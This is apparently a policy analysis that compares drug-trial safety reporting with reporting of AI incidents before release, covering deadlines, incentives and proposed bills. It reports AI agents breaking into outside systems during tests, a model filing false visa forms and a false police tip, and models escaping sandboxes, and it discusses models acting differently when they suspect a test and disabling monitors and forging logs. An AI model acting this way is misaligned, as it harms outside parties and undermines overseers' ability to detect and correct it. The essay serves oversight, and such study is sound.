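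Anthropic reviewed a separate group of cases in which Claude models hacked real organisations during security tests. It wrote that previous system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, including recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It considered the new cases more serious than those in the cards. A drug sponsor that wrote this about a patient's reaction would have to treat the reaction as unexpected.

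Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safety when it works on its own and its tendency to take shortcuts in tests. These categories are too broad for a false murder tip to count as an expected event under drug-trial rules. The card also shows that the model was already public nine months before it wrote to the police, so a reporting duty that covered only unreleased models would have missed the case. Drug-trial rules, by contrast, can apply to a medicine already on sale if a company is testing it for another use.

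A company may never write a system card for a model it never releases. If there were no card to compare against, every odd thing the model did would count as unexpected, and this part of the test would filter out nothing.

### Whether the model caused it

Causation is the easiest of the three questions to answer here, though it is the hardest in a drug trial, where investigators must estimate how often the harm would have occurred without the drug. No such estimate is needed for the 700 attacks on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried them out. OpenAI also has records of the text the agents generated while working out what to do, including a passage in which one agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

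The design of the test also played a part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Many of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted, so days of hacking did not improve their scores. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online about a stricter version of the grading.

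A developer could therefore blame the impossible tasks, as a drug company might blame a doctor for giving too high a dose. That explanation should affect what the developer does next, but not whether it reports the incident. Drug law requires only a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible, and no one told the agents to attack another company.

The police tip is the most debatable case. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks and carry them out, and the instructions allowed it to use forms, so one could fairly say that the model followed a careless instruction. But the model also made up a witness, which nobody had asked for, and that is enough evidence to suspect the model as well as the instruction.

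The hard part of investigating an AI incident is finding out whose model was involved. In a drug trial, the sponsor can look up what a patient took, and then has to work out whether it caused the illness. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but the agent's link to OpenAI became clear only on 20 July, when the two companies compared their evidence. The State Department and the Philadelphia police did not know they had been dealing with a model until Anthropic told them.

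### When the reports would have been due

None of the incidents put anyone in immediate danger of death, so the 7-day limit would not apply. If each counted as a significant finding, the developer would have had 15 days to report it. The deadlines below count from the day the developer knew what its model had done.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Report due | When the developer told the organisation affected |
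|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 4 August | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | About 10 August | About 25 August | 10 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | Early or mid-October | 8 October |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 13 October | 7 October |

The Medicare breach is the only incident that OpenAI would clearly have reported late, by about two weeks. Drug regulators do not accept its reason for waiting, which was that it wanted to complete its investigation. In the EU, a sponsor's reporting period starts when it has a few basic facts, and it can send the rest later. OpenAI presumably knew by mid-August which portal its model had entered and when, which would have been enough for a first report.

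The US drug rule would have been less strict, because its 15 days start when the sponsor decides that a finding qualifies for reporting, and OpenAI could have argued that it was still deciding.

The deadline for reporting the Hugging Face incident depends heavily on what counts as knowing. If the reporting period had started with the alert of 5 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Starting from the alert of 27 June, it would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. If the period had started when the team saw the message board in late May, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

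Only the earliest of these dates would have given a regulator much time to act. A regulator with the power to impose something like a clinical hold might have stopped the security tests until OpenAI could explain how the agents had reached the internet. It might also have agreed with the on-call staff that stopping was unnecessary, as FDA's reviewers agreed with the fialuridine investigators about liver enzymes. But someone outside the company would have had the May and June observations together, which the managers handling the July alert did not have.

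Outsiders cannot easily establish which of these dates is right. METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. The public has only OpenAI's account of what the company knew in May and June. FDA can settle this kind of question about a drug sponsor by inspecting the sponsor's records.

A drug-style rule would have required Google to tell an authority within 15 days. Google's two months of silence towards the public would not have broken it, because drug sponsors report to the regulator in confidence. Nor would the rule have required Google to warn the three companies. In a drug trial the injured person is a patient whose doctor already knows, so reporting deadlines do not need to provide for victims who are unaware of what has happened to them. Curi and colleagues report that the White House task force on AI told Anthropic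 to be fully open with both the organisations involved and the public, which is more than drug law requires.

### The 72 days before anyone noticed the tip

The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of those days, so a 15-day deadline would have begun only after that, and Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare. Hoefer observes that the case involves at least three different clocks, and a reporting rule of this kind controls only the last. Even if Anthropic had reported the tip within an hour of discovering it, the police would not have learned of the July tip until the end of September.

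Stricter deadlines therefore help little in cases like this one. The task force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by insisting that companies report incidents immediately, which would have saved the police nine days. The Medicare breach also went unnoticed for about seven weeks, and OpenAI then waited a month to report it.

An incident can happen again if it isn't detected quickly. The model filed the first false visa application in May. If Anthropic had found it within a few weeks, it could have corrected the task before the model filed 19 more in August.

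Drug trials have this problem too, but less often, because doctors examine the patients and must report any serious event immediately. The problem gets worse when patients go home, as with the fialuridine patient who died after his study's follow-up had ended.

An AI developer has no equivalent of the doctor who watches a trial patient, but it can record everything a model does, at any hour. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find earlier cases in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No staff could read that many, so the company needs software that recognises bad actions. This is difficult because a false tip about a murder looks a lot like an ordinary form.

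FDA wants drug sponsors to review safety data on a fixed schedule. If Anthropic had done the same and searched its test records every 30 days for forms sent to real websites, it would have found the tip by the middle of August.

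## Where the comparison between drug trials and AI testing fails

Judging the incidents of 2026 by drug-trial rules takes for granted that AI testing is enough like a drug trial for those rules to work. That depends on five premises, which are roughly true of drug trials and would have to be true of AI testing as well:

1. Testing is a distinct period with a known start.
2. The company knows who is at risk, and those people have agreed to it.
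3. The company can compare what happens with a written list of what it expected.
4. Someone can find out what caused a harm.
5. The company has good reasons to report bad news.

If all five conditions hold, a duty to report within days should let the authorities learn about a dangerous model while research on it continues. AI developers can probably find the cause of a problem more easily than drug sponsors can. The comparison is weaker on the other four points, and the difference in incentives is the hardest to fix.

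### When testing starts and stops

A drug trial has an obvious first day, when somebody takes the first dose. The drug normally stays the same throughout, so everyone knows which product a safety report is about.

It is hard to decide what counts as a new AI product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether governments could apply the FDA's approval system to frontier models. They point out that a developer or customer can change how risky a model is by training it further or connecting it to new software. Employees may be using one version while testers examine a second and the public uses a third. The period before a model's release is therefore much less clearly defined than the period of a drug trial.

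A law can still set a starting point for reporting. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models based mainly on aircraft certification, would require developers to get permission before any training run above a set amount of computing. A law could require reporting from the same point without requiring permission. The duty to report could continue after release, just as drug companies must report harms after a drug goes on sale.

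A regulator has more trouble adding up incidents for an AI model than for a drug, because the model keeps changing. Suppose the company in the arthritis trial had altered its molecule every month. The 12 heart attacks in the treated group might then have been spread over 12 slightly different drugs, and nobody could have said whether any one of them was dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. An AI developer can respond to almost any incident report by saying that it involved an old version.

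Successive versions of a model often share most of their training, so a fault in one is some evidence that the next will have it, just as a reaction to one ACE inhibitor is some evidence that another will cause it. But this evidence is weaker than evidence from the same version, and a regulator would need to know what the developer had changed between incidents.

Abandoning an AI model also removes less risk than abandoning a drug. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can be shelved with little risk that anyone will seize and use it. A thief who copies the weights of an abandoned model can run it, so a developer may still have something to report about a model it stopped testing a year ago.

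### People who never agreed to take part

Patients in a trial sign a consent form and can leave at any time. If a safety report reveals a new danger, the sponsor may have to change the form, and patients can reconsider taking part. This is partly why a regulator can reasonably let a risky trial continue. The organisations whose computers AI models entered during tests in 2026 had not agreed to the tests and did not stand to benefit from them.

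Drug law controls research more strictly when consent is missing. Emergency research on patients who cannot consent, for example, may not start without FDA's written permission. By the same reasoning, a developer should need permission before running any test that could plausibly harm outsiders, and reporting afterward would not be enough.

Developers could answer that they do not plan to expose outsiders, whereas emergency researchers intend to treat unconscious patients. That answer has been weaker since the summer of 2026, because a company that knows its models have broken out of test environments cannot regard another escape as a remote possibility.

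The objection is sound, and it is a reason not to rely on reports alone. Reports are still worth having because outsiders who do not know that a model was involved depend on the developer to disclose it.

An AI model could also do harm on a larger scale than a trial drug. In the London trial of 2006, the drug could injure only the six men who received it. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and damage to one computer network can spread to others. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, are likely to pose far greater risks to society than the riskiest medical devices, because businesses use them throughout the economy.

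Safety reports are a way of learning from things that have already gone wrong. American drug law developed through disasters, and Congress was able to pass better laws after the poisonous antibacterial syrup of 1937 and after thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell hope that AI regulation can improve through similar trial and error, but they admit that this approach has a serious weakness if the worst harms are hard to recover from.

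Incident reports help most when small accidents come before large ones of the same kind. This seems true of computer break-ins, which have ranged from trivial to serious. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first visible incident could be the attack. For dangers like that, the useful parallel in drug law is the duty to report alarming laboratory results before any patient has been hurt.

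### No short list of expected effects

Regulators know which of a new drug's many possible harms to check for first. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have spent decades measuring liver damage and working out how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do the same for frontier AI at present. People can name some of the harms it might cause but have no sound way to estimate how likely they are, and they have not yet thought of others.

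Testing can miss problems that testers do not imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with stress tests of whether a financial company could survive a crisis. Stress tests run before the 2008 crash did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Not knowing which harms to expect from a model is a strong argument against approving it, because approval requires a prediction that the product is safe. It is a much weaker argument against reporting. In a drug trial, the list of expected reactions only keeps familiar events out of the urgent reports. If an AI developer's list is too short, the regulator gets too many reports, which is a real problem, as FDA's cancer office found. But the regulator would still receive reports of harms that nobody imagined, because those harms would not be on the list.

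A regulator would still need some filter, and the limits a developer sets for its model may work better than a list of predictions. A developer can forbid a model to use the internet without foreseeing everything it might do there. The federal guidance of October 2026 takes this approach, since its test is whether an agent broke its operator's limits. Written limits also have gaps, as the false tip to the police showed, and if only written limits counted, the company with the fewest limits would also have the fewest incidents to report. These are good reasons for the guidance to include implicit limits as well.

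Developers can also write down what they expect a model to be able to do. Under Salvador's plan, a company would estimate before training how the model's abilities would progress, and regulators could compare that estimate with tests run partway through. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will learn to break into a well-defended network only at the end of training, but the model can do it halfway through. That result is unexpected in much the same sense as a drug reaction worse than the brochure describes, even though nobody has been hurt.

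A developer might predict that its model will be able to do almost anything, so that no test result counts as a surprise. Drug sponsors are similarly tempted to write long lists of expected side effects, so regulators restrict what they can include. The temptation is probably weaker in AI, because a company that predicts a dangerous ability has to explain what precautions it took.

### Models that suspect a test

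A patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. But patients who know they are getting a new drug may feel better for that reason alone, and blinding guards against this effect.

Unlike a drug, an AI model may respond to being tested. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. When they wrote in 2024, this was largely a worry about the future. Since then, models have often remarked during tests that they might be in one. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere, but it makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring.

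Tests reveal less about a model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model takes some forbidden action in one out of every 100 real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs. Testers will then see the action about once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the true rate. If they do 1,000 runs, they have about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the model never suspected a test, that chance would be about 0.004 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Once employees give the model 10,000 real tasks a day, it will take the forbidden action about 100 times a day.

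A model that mistakes a real computer for part of an exercise is also dangerous, because it may attack the computer without any of the caution it would show if it knew the computer belonged to a stranger.

Drug researchers make the placebo look like the drug so that participants can't easily tell which one they are taking. AI testers can try something similar by building tests from copies of real work. This is harder than making a convincing placebo, because a capable model can look for clues that the work is not real, and more capable models may find more of them.

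Because a model may recognize that it is being tested, the absence of alarming test reports is much weaker evidence of safety than a clean trial is for a drug. Reports of alarming behavior in tests are still useful, since a model that misbehaves even when it may suspect a test is unlikely to be safer in real use. A regulator that wants to know how a model behaves therefore needs reports on its internal use, where the tasks are real, as well as on its tests.

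### Running the incident again

When Emma ruptured a tendon in the arthritis trial, the company could not repeat the event to see whether the drug had caused it. At best, a doctor can stop the drug and start it again, as happened with Ben's headaches, but no doctor would do that to a patient with liver failure.

An AI developer can often recreate an incident a thousand times in an afternoon. Suppose a model repairing software switched off a monitoring program that kept interrupting it, then forged the records. The developer can restore the same model and give it the same files and the same request. Suppose the model switches off the monitor in 30 of 1,000 repeats, but in none of another 1,000 with the interruptions removed. That second result would be practically impossible if the interruptions made no difference. The developer now knows what triggers the behaviour and how often it happens.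 Learning as much in a drug trial could take hundreds of patients and a year.

The developer can also usually see at once from its logs which action the model took. Once a company knew that something had happened, it would have little excuse for taking weeks to decide whether its model was involved.

Rerunning a model can reveal only so much. If a behavior occurs only once in 100,000 runs, 1,000 repeats will miss it about 99 times out of 100. A developer cannot restore the internet to last month's state, or easily recreate a large group of agents that were messaging one another. The model may also notice that the repeat is a test. A model that can forge monitoring records can also damage the evidence, unless the company keeps a copy where the model cannot reach it.

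Repeating a test also finds the trigger without explaining why the model had the tendency. To learn which part of its training caused it, the developer might have to retrain the model differently, which can take months and is extremely expensive. Similarly, doctors can establish that many drugs cause side effects, such as a rash, long before anyone understands the chemistry, and FDA does not ask them to wait for that explanation.

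Causes are easier to investigate in AI testing than in drug trials, so an authority could fairly ask a developer to report more than a drug sponsor, including how often a behaviour recurs. But this work requires access to the model and the logs, which usually only the developer has before release.

### Who watches, and who reads the reports

Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA depends heavily on doctors and other professionals with their own standards. By contrast, an AI developer that tests its model in-house both runs the test and decides what to report.

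The White House accord of September 2026 partly divides these jobs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: a company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems. Only the outside evaluator is much like a trial doctor, and the accord creates no legal duty for anyone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

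Sponsors pay for drug trials, and the safety committee in the Rennes trial was not independent. Even so, a doctor who hides a patient's death may lose their career, while an AI tester who doesn't report a safety problem usually breaks no law.

Someone also has to be able to judge whether a report is alarming. Drug reviewers can compare it with decades of similar cases. Governments watch banks even more closely. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 examiners in US government agencies, who can consult hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. No authority has anything comparable for AI developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites smaller regulators in Britain for comparison, including the civil aviation regulator, with over 1,000 staff, and the nuclear regulator, with about 700.

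The institute also warns that a regulator without enough experts of its own will rely on the industry's experts. Even FDA's reviewers accepted the fialuridine investigators' explanation of the liver enzymes. An AI official is in a worse position than those reviewers were if he or she has to ask the developer what a log means.

Officials' inexperience with AI is a weaker objection to requiring reports than to requiring approval, because officials gain experience partly by reading reports. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the federal drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block new ones. The government gained that power a generation later, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. An AI office that had spent five years reading incident reports would know far better than today's officials what an approval standard should contain.

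### Reports that could help an attacker

A leaked report of a drug reaction may embarrass the company or help a competitor, but nobody can use it to hurt people. A criminal could use a report on how a model escaped its test environment to learn which safeguards fail. If the model broke into another system through a flaw that the system's owner has not yet fixed, the report is close to a set of instructions for attacking that system.

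Publishing the details of a test could also make its future results less reliable. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, and a model trained on a detailed account of a test may recognise the test later. Carpenter and Ezell list this kind of contamination among the reasons that test results can be misleading.

Many experts want more openness. In October 2026, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in an open letter calling for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

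Informing the public and keeping dangerous details secret conflict less than they seem to. The public can learn that a model broke into a company on a certain date, and what kind of system it reached, without learning how. Security researchers already tend to withhold the details of a flaw until it has been fixed. But the authority needs the technical details immediately, and holding them would make its files a target for spies and thieves. FDA's confidentiality rules mainly protect commercial secrets, and an AI authority would need much stronger protection. Salvador therefore recommends that the regulator screen its staff and secure its information before it takes on the job. If developers don't trust it to keep secrets, they will have a defensible reason to write vague reports.

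### Why a company would report bad news

Hinton has also called for an AI approval system modelled on FDA's, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). In a podcast released on 6 October, he argued that a company has to convince FDA before it can sell a new drug, which he thought takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he wanted at least that much for AI. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the podcast, adds that he guessed only a year or two might be left before the situation becomes much worse.

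Hinton was talking about keeping dangerous products off the market, but approval also affects what companies disclose while they are still testing. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would have wanted for itself, so the company does more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. They also point out that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so even a very profitable company will keep needing approval and has reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next drug.

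Some evidence suggests that drug companies are much slower to finish studies after approval, when the incentive is weaker. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised further studies after approval. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments, or 31 per cent, and had submitted another eight for review. Some of the remaining studies may have needed more time, but the same companies had finished every trial they needed for approval.

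American AI developers do not need approval to sell a model. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (Meyers West and Kak, 2024) argues that the industry therefore lacks the drug companies' motive to obey the law, and that rich technology firms often budget for fines as a yearly expense.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting a finding would cost a company $20 million in delays, and that the authorities would have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it if the company kept quiet. A drug sponsor caught hiding the finding might lose a drug worth $1 billion. An AI developer would face at most $1 million for a first violation of the American state laws, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

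| Company | Loss if caught | Average cost of hiding | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sponsor | $1 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| AI developer under US state law | $1 million | $100,000 | $20 million |
| AI developer under EU law | $600 million | $60 million | $20 million |

The drug sponsor is better off reporting, but the AI developer in California is better off keeping quiet because the fine is smaller than the cost of reporting. Better inspections would not change this, since the fine is too small even if the company is certain to be caught. A large enough fine can create some of the incentive to report that an approval requirement does, as the European figure shows, but the EU's duty to report may not apply before release.

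These calculations leave out reputation, lawsuits and conscience, which can also lead a company to report. In 2026, several developers disclosed incidents that no law clearly required them to report. But Google told the public about its model's intrusions only when a newspaper asked, so goodwill is not a reliable substitute for a penalty.

The sums also overstate the benefit of requiring approval, because the requirement can give a sponsor a reason to hide a finding. If a finding would certainly block approval of the $1 billion drug, the sponsor is sure to lose the drug by reporting it and has only a one-in-ten chance of losing the drug by hiding it. The drug system avoids this problem most of the time because few reports end a programme. An approval system for AI that banned a model after every bad report would probably receive very few such reports.

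### The gate that the United States may already have

The claim that American developers need nobody's permission is now more doubtful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House has created a disguised licensing system, although the executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory approval. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic could not find a workable way to enforce the ban, so it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks.

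If the government can do this whenever it is worried, developers risk more than a small fine. But the Cato Institute complains that nobody outside the White House knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It expects companies that refuse the voluntary tests to suffer for it.

A threat of this sort may persuade a company to hand over its model for testing, but it is much less likely to make the company candid. A drug sponsor that reports a liver injury knows roughly what FDA will do and on what grounds, and can ask it to reconsider. A developer that reports a model's escape can't count on any of this, and may fear that an official will use the report to justify shutting down the product. The Cato Institute also dislikes FDA-style approval, but considers it more predictable than the current system. Its argument is persuasive on the narrower question of whether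 companies will report honestly.

### Reporting without approval

American drug trials cannot show whether reporting works by itself, because regulators have never relied on it alone. When FDA wrote its detailed rules on trials in 1963, companies already needed its approval to sell a new drug. Companies that failed to report from trials have therefore always risked losing that approval.

The state laws on leaks of personal data provide some evidence of how reporting duties work without licensing, since they bind companies that need no licence to keep a customer database. Those companies have reason to obey because stolen data often turns up elsewhere, and a company that kept quiet will have to explain why. AI developers face the same pressure when a model harms an outsider who notices, as Hugging Face did, but not when a model deceives its developer and affects nothing outside the company.

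In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) see a system for reporting harms as a practical way to move from voluntary promises to rules that a government can enforce. They recommend it partly because testing may miss many risks that become apparent only after release. They also insist that the system must give people reasons to take part. Under their proposal, both users and developers report harms, so the authority has a way to catch a developer that leaves something out. Before release, a model has no customers to provide this check, so it would have to come from employees, outside testers or inspectors.

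Salvador is more doubtful about doing without approval. He advises governments to consider requiring it in any system of AI regulation because it encourages companies to be open and to comply. But the first difficulty with his plan is that a company might use a model without permission, for example internally. Requiring approval before sale gives an authority no power over a developer that does not want to sell. If companies increasingly keep their best models for their own use, as some researchers expect, then for those models they would not have the incentive that makes drug sponsors report. To recreate that incentive, a government would have to require permission for training or internal use, as the IND does for trials, or at least be able to stop either.

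Given the politics, reporting is likely to come before strict limits, if either comes at all. In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Congress has not passed any. Hinton attended a closed briefing for US senators before his October interview and came away slightly more hopeful, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). But he cautioned that the senators who came were already worried about AI and did not represent Congress as a whole.

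## Proposals for a pre-release AI reporting duty

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked Congress to create a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, so that an AI company that found a dangerous new ability in its model would have somewhere to report it. By the summer of 2026, members of Congress had drafted versions that would make reporting compulsory. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that one of the 11 bills covered incident reporting and outside audits, but that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

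GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, deals directly with what happens before release. It recommends that governments:

- include near misses in compulsory reporting
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an action to the AI agent behind it
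- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out legal protections, known as safe harbours, for companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices to make in designing a reporting system. The right-hand column of this table applies their scheme to US drug trials.

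| Choice | Options | US drug trials |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Mainly learning, with penalties for silence |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside groups, governments | Doctors to the sponsor, and the sponsor to FDA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety |
| How close to harm | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Harm, and hazards found in the laboratory |
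| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Known to FDA, which keeps the filing confidential |
| What follows | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Warnings to other doctors, inspections, clinical holds |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not voluntarily report its mistakes. They suggest governments may need separate systems for the two. Safety reporting in drug trials comes fairly close to achieving both, but only because it is compulsory and the sponsor usually suffers more for hiding a harm than for reporting it.

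Gailmard and colleagues say an adverse-event system has to define which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and when, who receives and uses it, and what penalties and protections apply. Wei and Heim's seven choices don't include the deadline, although deadlines have caused much of the trouble in drug reporting.

### What should trigger a report

In Wei and Heim's stages of harm, a model's tendency to use any password it finds, for example, would be a hazard. The hazard becomes a situation when the model works on a computer where people have left passwords it can find. Logging in to a stranger's server without changing anything would be a near miss, and deleting the stranger's files would be harm.

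The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's four categories of critical safety incident but, unlike California's law, counts the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of the model even if no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control, though the bill's definitions do not explain the phrase.

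The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in June, would cover much more. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to deceive testers, evade oversight or resist being shut down. They would also have to report certain abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, even if the model had never used them. This second requirement closely matches the drug sponsor's duty to report alarming animal and laboratory results.

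Moran's bill also has a narrower exception for tests than California's law. It excludes bad behaviour only if a test designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use. A developer therefore could not leave out an alarming result merely because the test was designed to produce it, though the developer would still judge what the result indicated.

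The idea of reporting near misses comes from aviation and similar industries, and drug law has no real equivalent. Moran's bill would require developers to report a near miss only if something other than their safeguards, such as luck, prevented serious harm. That is a sensible test for urgent reports, but a safeguard that blocks 1,000 attempts in a month is under a lot of strain, and developers should report that to a regulator too, though less urgently.

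Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only of a few severe, narrowly defined events and leave other reporting voluntary, because broad or vague duties produce poor data. But their proposal is meant for released products. Before release, a model has no customers who could report problems, so a voluntary system would depend almost entirely on the developer's goodwill.

### The deadline

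Under Moran's bill, a developer would have seven days to report an event once it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred. It could send the information it has by then and add the rest later. The Commerce Department would set a shorter deadline for cases of imminent or continuing danger.

Anthropic has proposed a different arrangement in a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk after finishing their assessment. A slow assessment would postpone this deadline, just as a slow decision postpones an American drug sponsor's 15-day deadline.

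The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety information among AI developers, advises against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The advice is in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides the Forum presented at a federal workshop in May 2026. EU drug law already addresses this concern well by requiring a few basic facts quickly and the analysis later.

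### Who reports, and to whom

Under Anthropic's draft, the outside evaluator would report directly to the Commerce Department, whereas a trial doctor reports to the sponsor. AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator might still be lenient with a company that could hire someone else the next year. The duty would cover only the most serious dangers, such as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, so few evaluators would ever have to report one.

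Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several groups, because each sees different things. They cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. A reporting system for AI could similarly take reports from engineers, outside testers and the owners of computers that a model has entered.

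The US government has not settled on who should receive the reports. Moran's bill names the Commerce Department, while the federal practices of October invite reports to NIST, the NSA and CISA. According to Hoefer, the White House task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design another process. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to report incidents and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down dangerous models. That power would be the nearest thing in AI to a clinical hold. A developer should not have to work out which of these offices to call during an emergency. European drug sponsors send their reports to one database, which passes them on.

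### Evidence and independent investigation

A report is much less useful if the records behind it are gone. Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for tamper-evident logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, an analysis of the cause, and stronger controls before the system restarts. These ideas come mostly from cybersecurity, although drug investigators must also keep records that FDA can inspect.

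GovAI recommends better tracing of AI agents, so that the victim of an AI break-in could find out whose model was responsible and alert the developer instead of waiting for the developer to notice. In drug trials, it is rarely unclear whose product was involved.

For serious cases, GovAI also wants someone other than the developer to investigate. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face breach, but it did so voluntarily, and GovAI thinks the limited scope of their review left important questions unanswered. The usual model for independent investigation is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. In 2021 the Belfer Center at Harvard brought together more than 70 experts to consider a similar body for cyberattacks. Drug regulation has no close equivalent to the board, and the inquiries into fialuridine and the Rennes trial were set up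 specially after people had died.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Investigators should therefore rely much more on logs than on a model's own explanation of what it did.

### Passing the lessons on

A drug sponsor must warn every doctor it supplies with the drug, but it need not warn rival companies. GovAI wants AI developers to share what they learn across the industry, which is closer to practice in aviation and cybersecurity. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that even the EU does not require developers to share such lessons routinely.

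In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this sharing, which is continuous and goes in all directions, from reporting, which usually goes from a company to an authority after an incident. It warns against rules under which sharing information accidentally creates a duty to report. Under such rules, an engineer might hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness. A rule can avoid this if the incident itself triggers the duty, whether or not anyone has discussed it.

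Reports are also easier to compare if they share a format. According to NIST, work on an international standard for the contents of AI incident reports has drawn on FDA's reporting forms, a catalogue of software flaws, and California's law.

### Legal protection for candid reports

Hoefer explains that a company's lawyers might dislike a candid report because it sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. US drug law offers limited reassurance by providing that a safety report is not an admission.

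Moran's bill goes much further. It would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer in court, and bar any government from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. But agencies could still act on a report to prevent danger to the public or to enforce the reporting duty, and victims could still sue if they had evidence from elsewhere.

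The protection in court seems reasonable, because the original logs would remain available to a victim. The ban on regulatory use is too broad. An agency that wanted to restrict a model would have to argue that it was preventing a danger rather than regulating, and the company's lawyers would surely dispute that. The FDA can impose a clinical hold based on what a safety report contains, and the reports would protect few patients if it could not.

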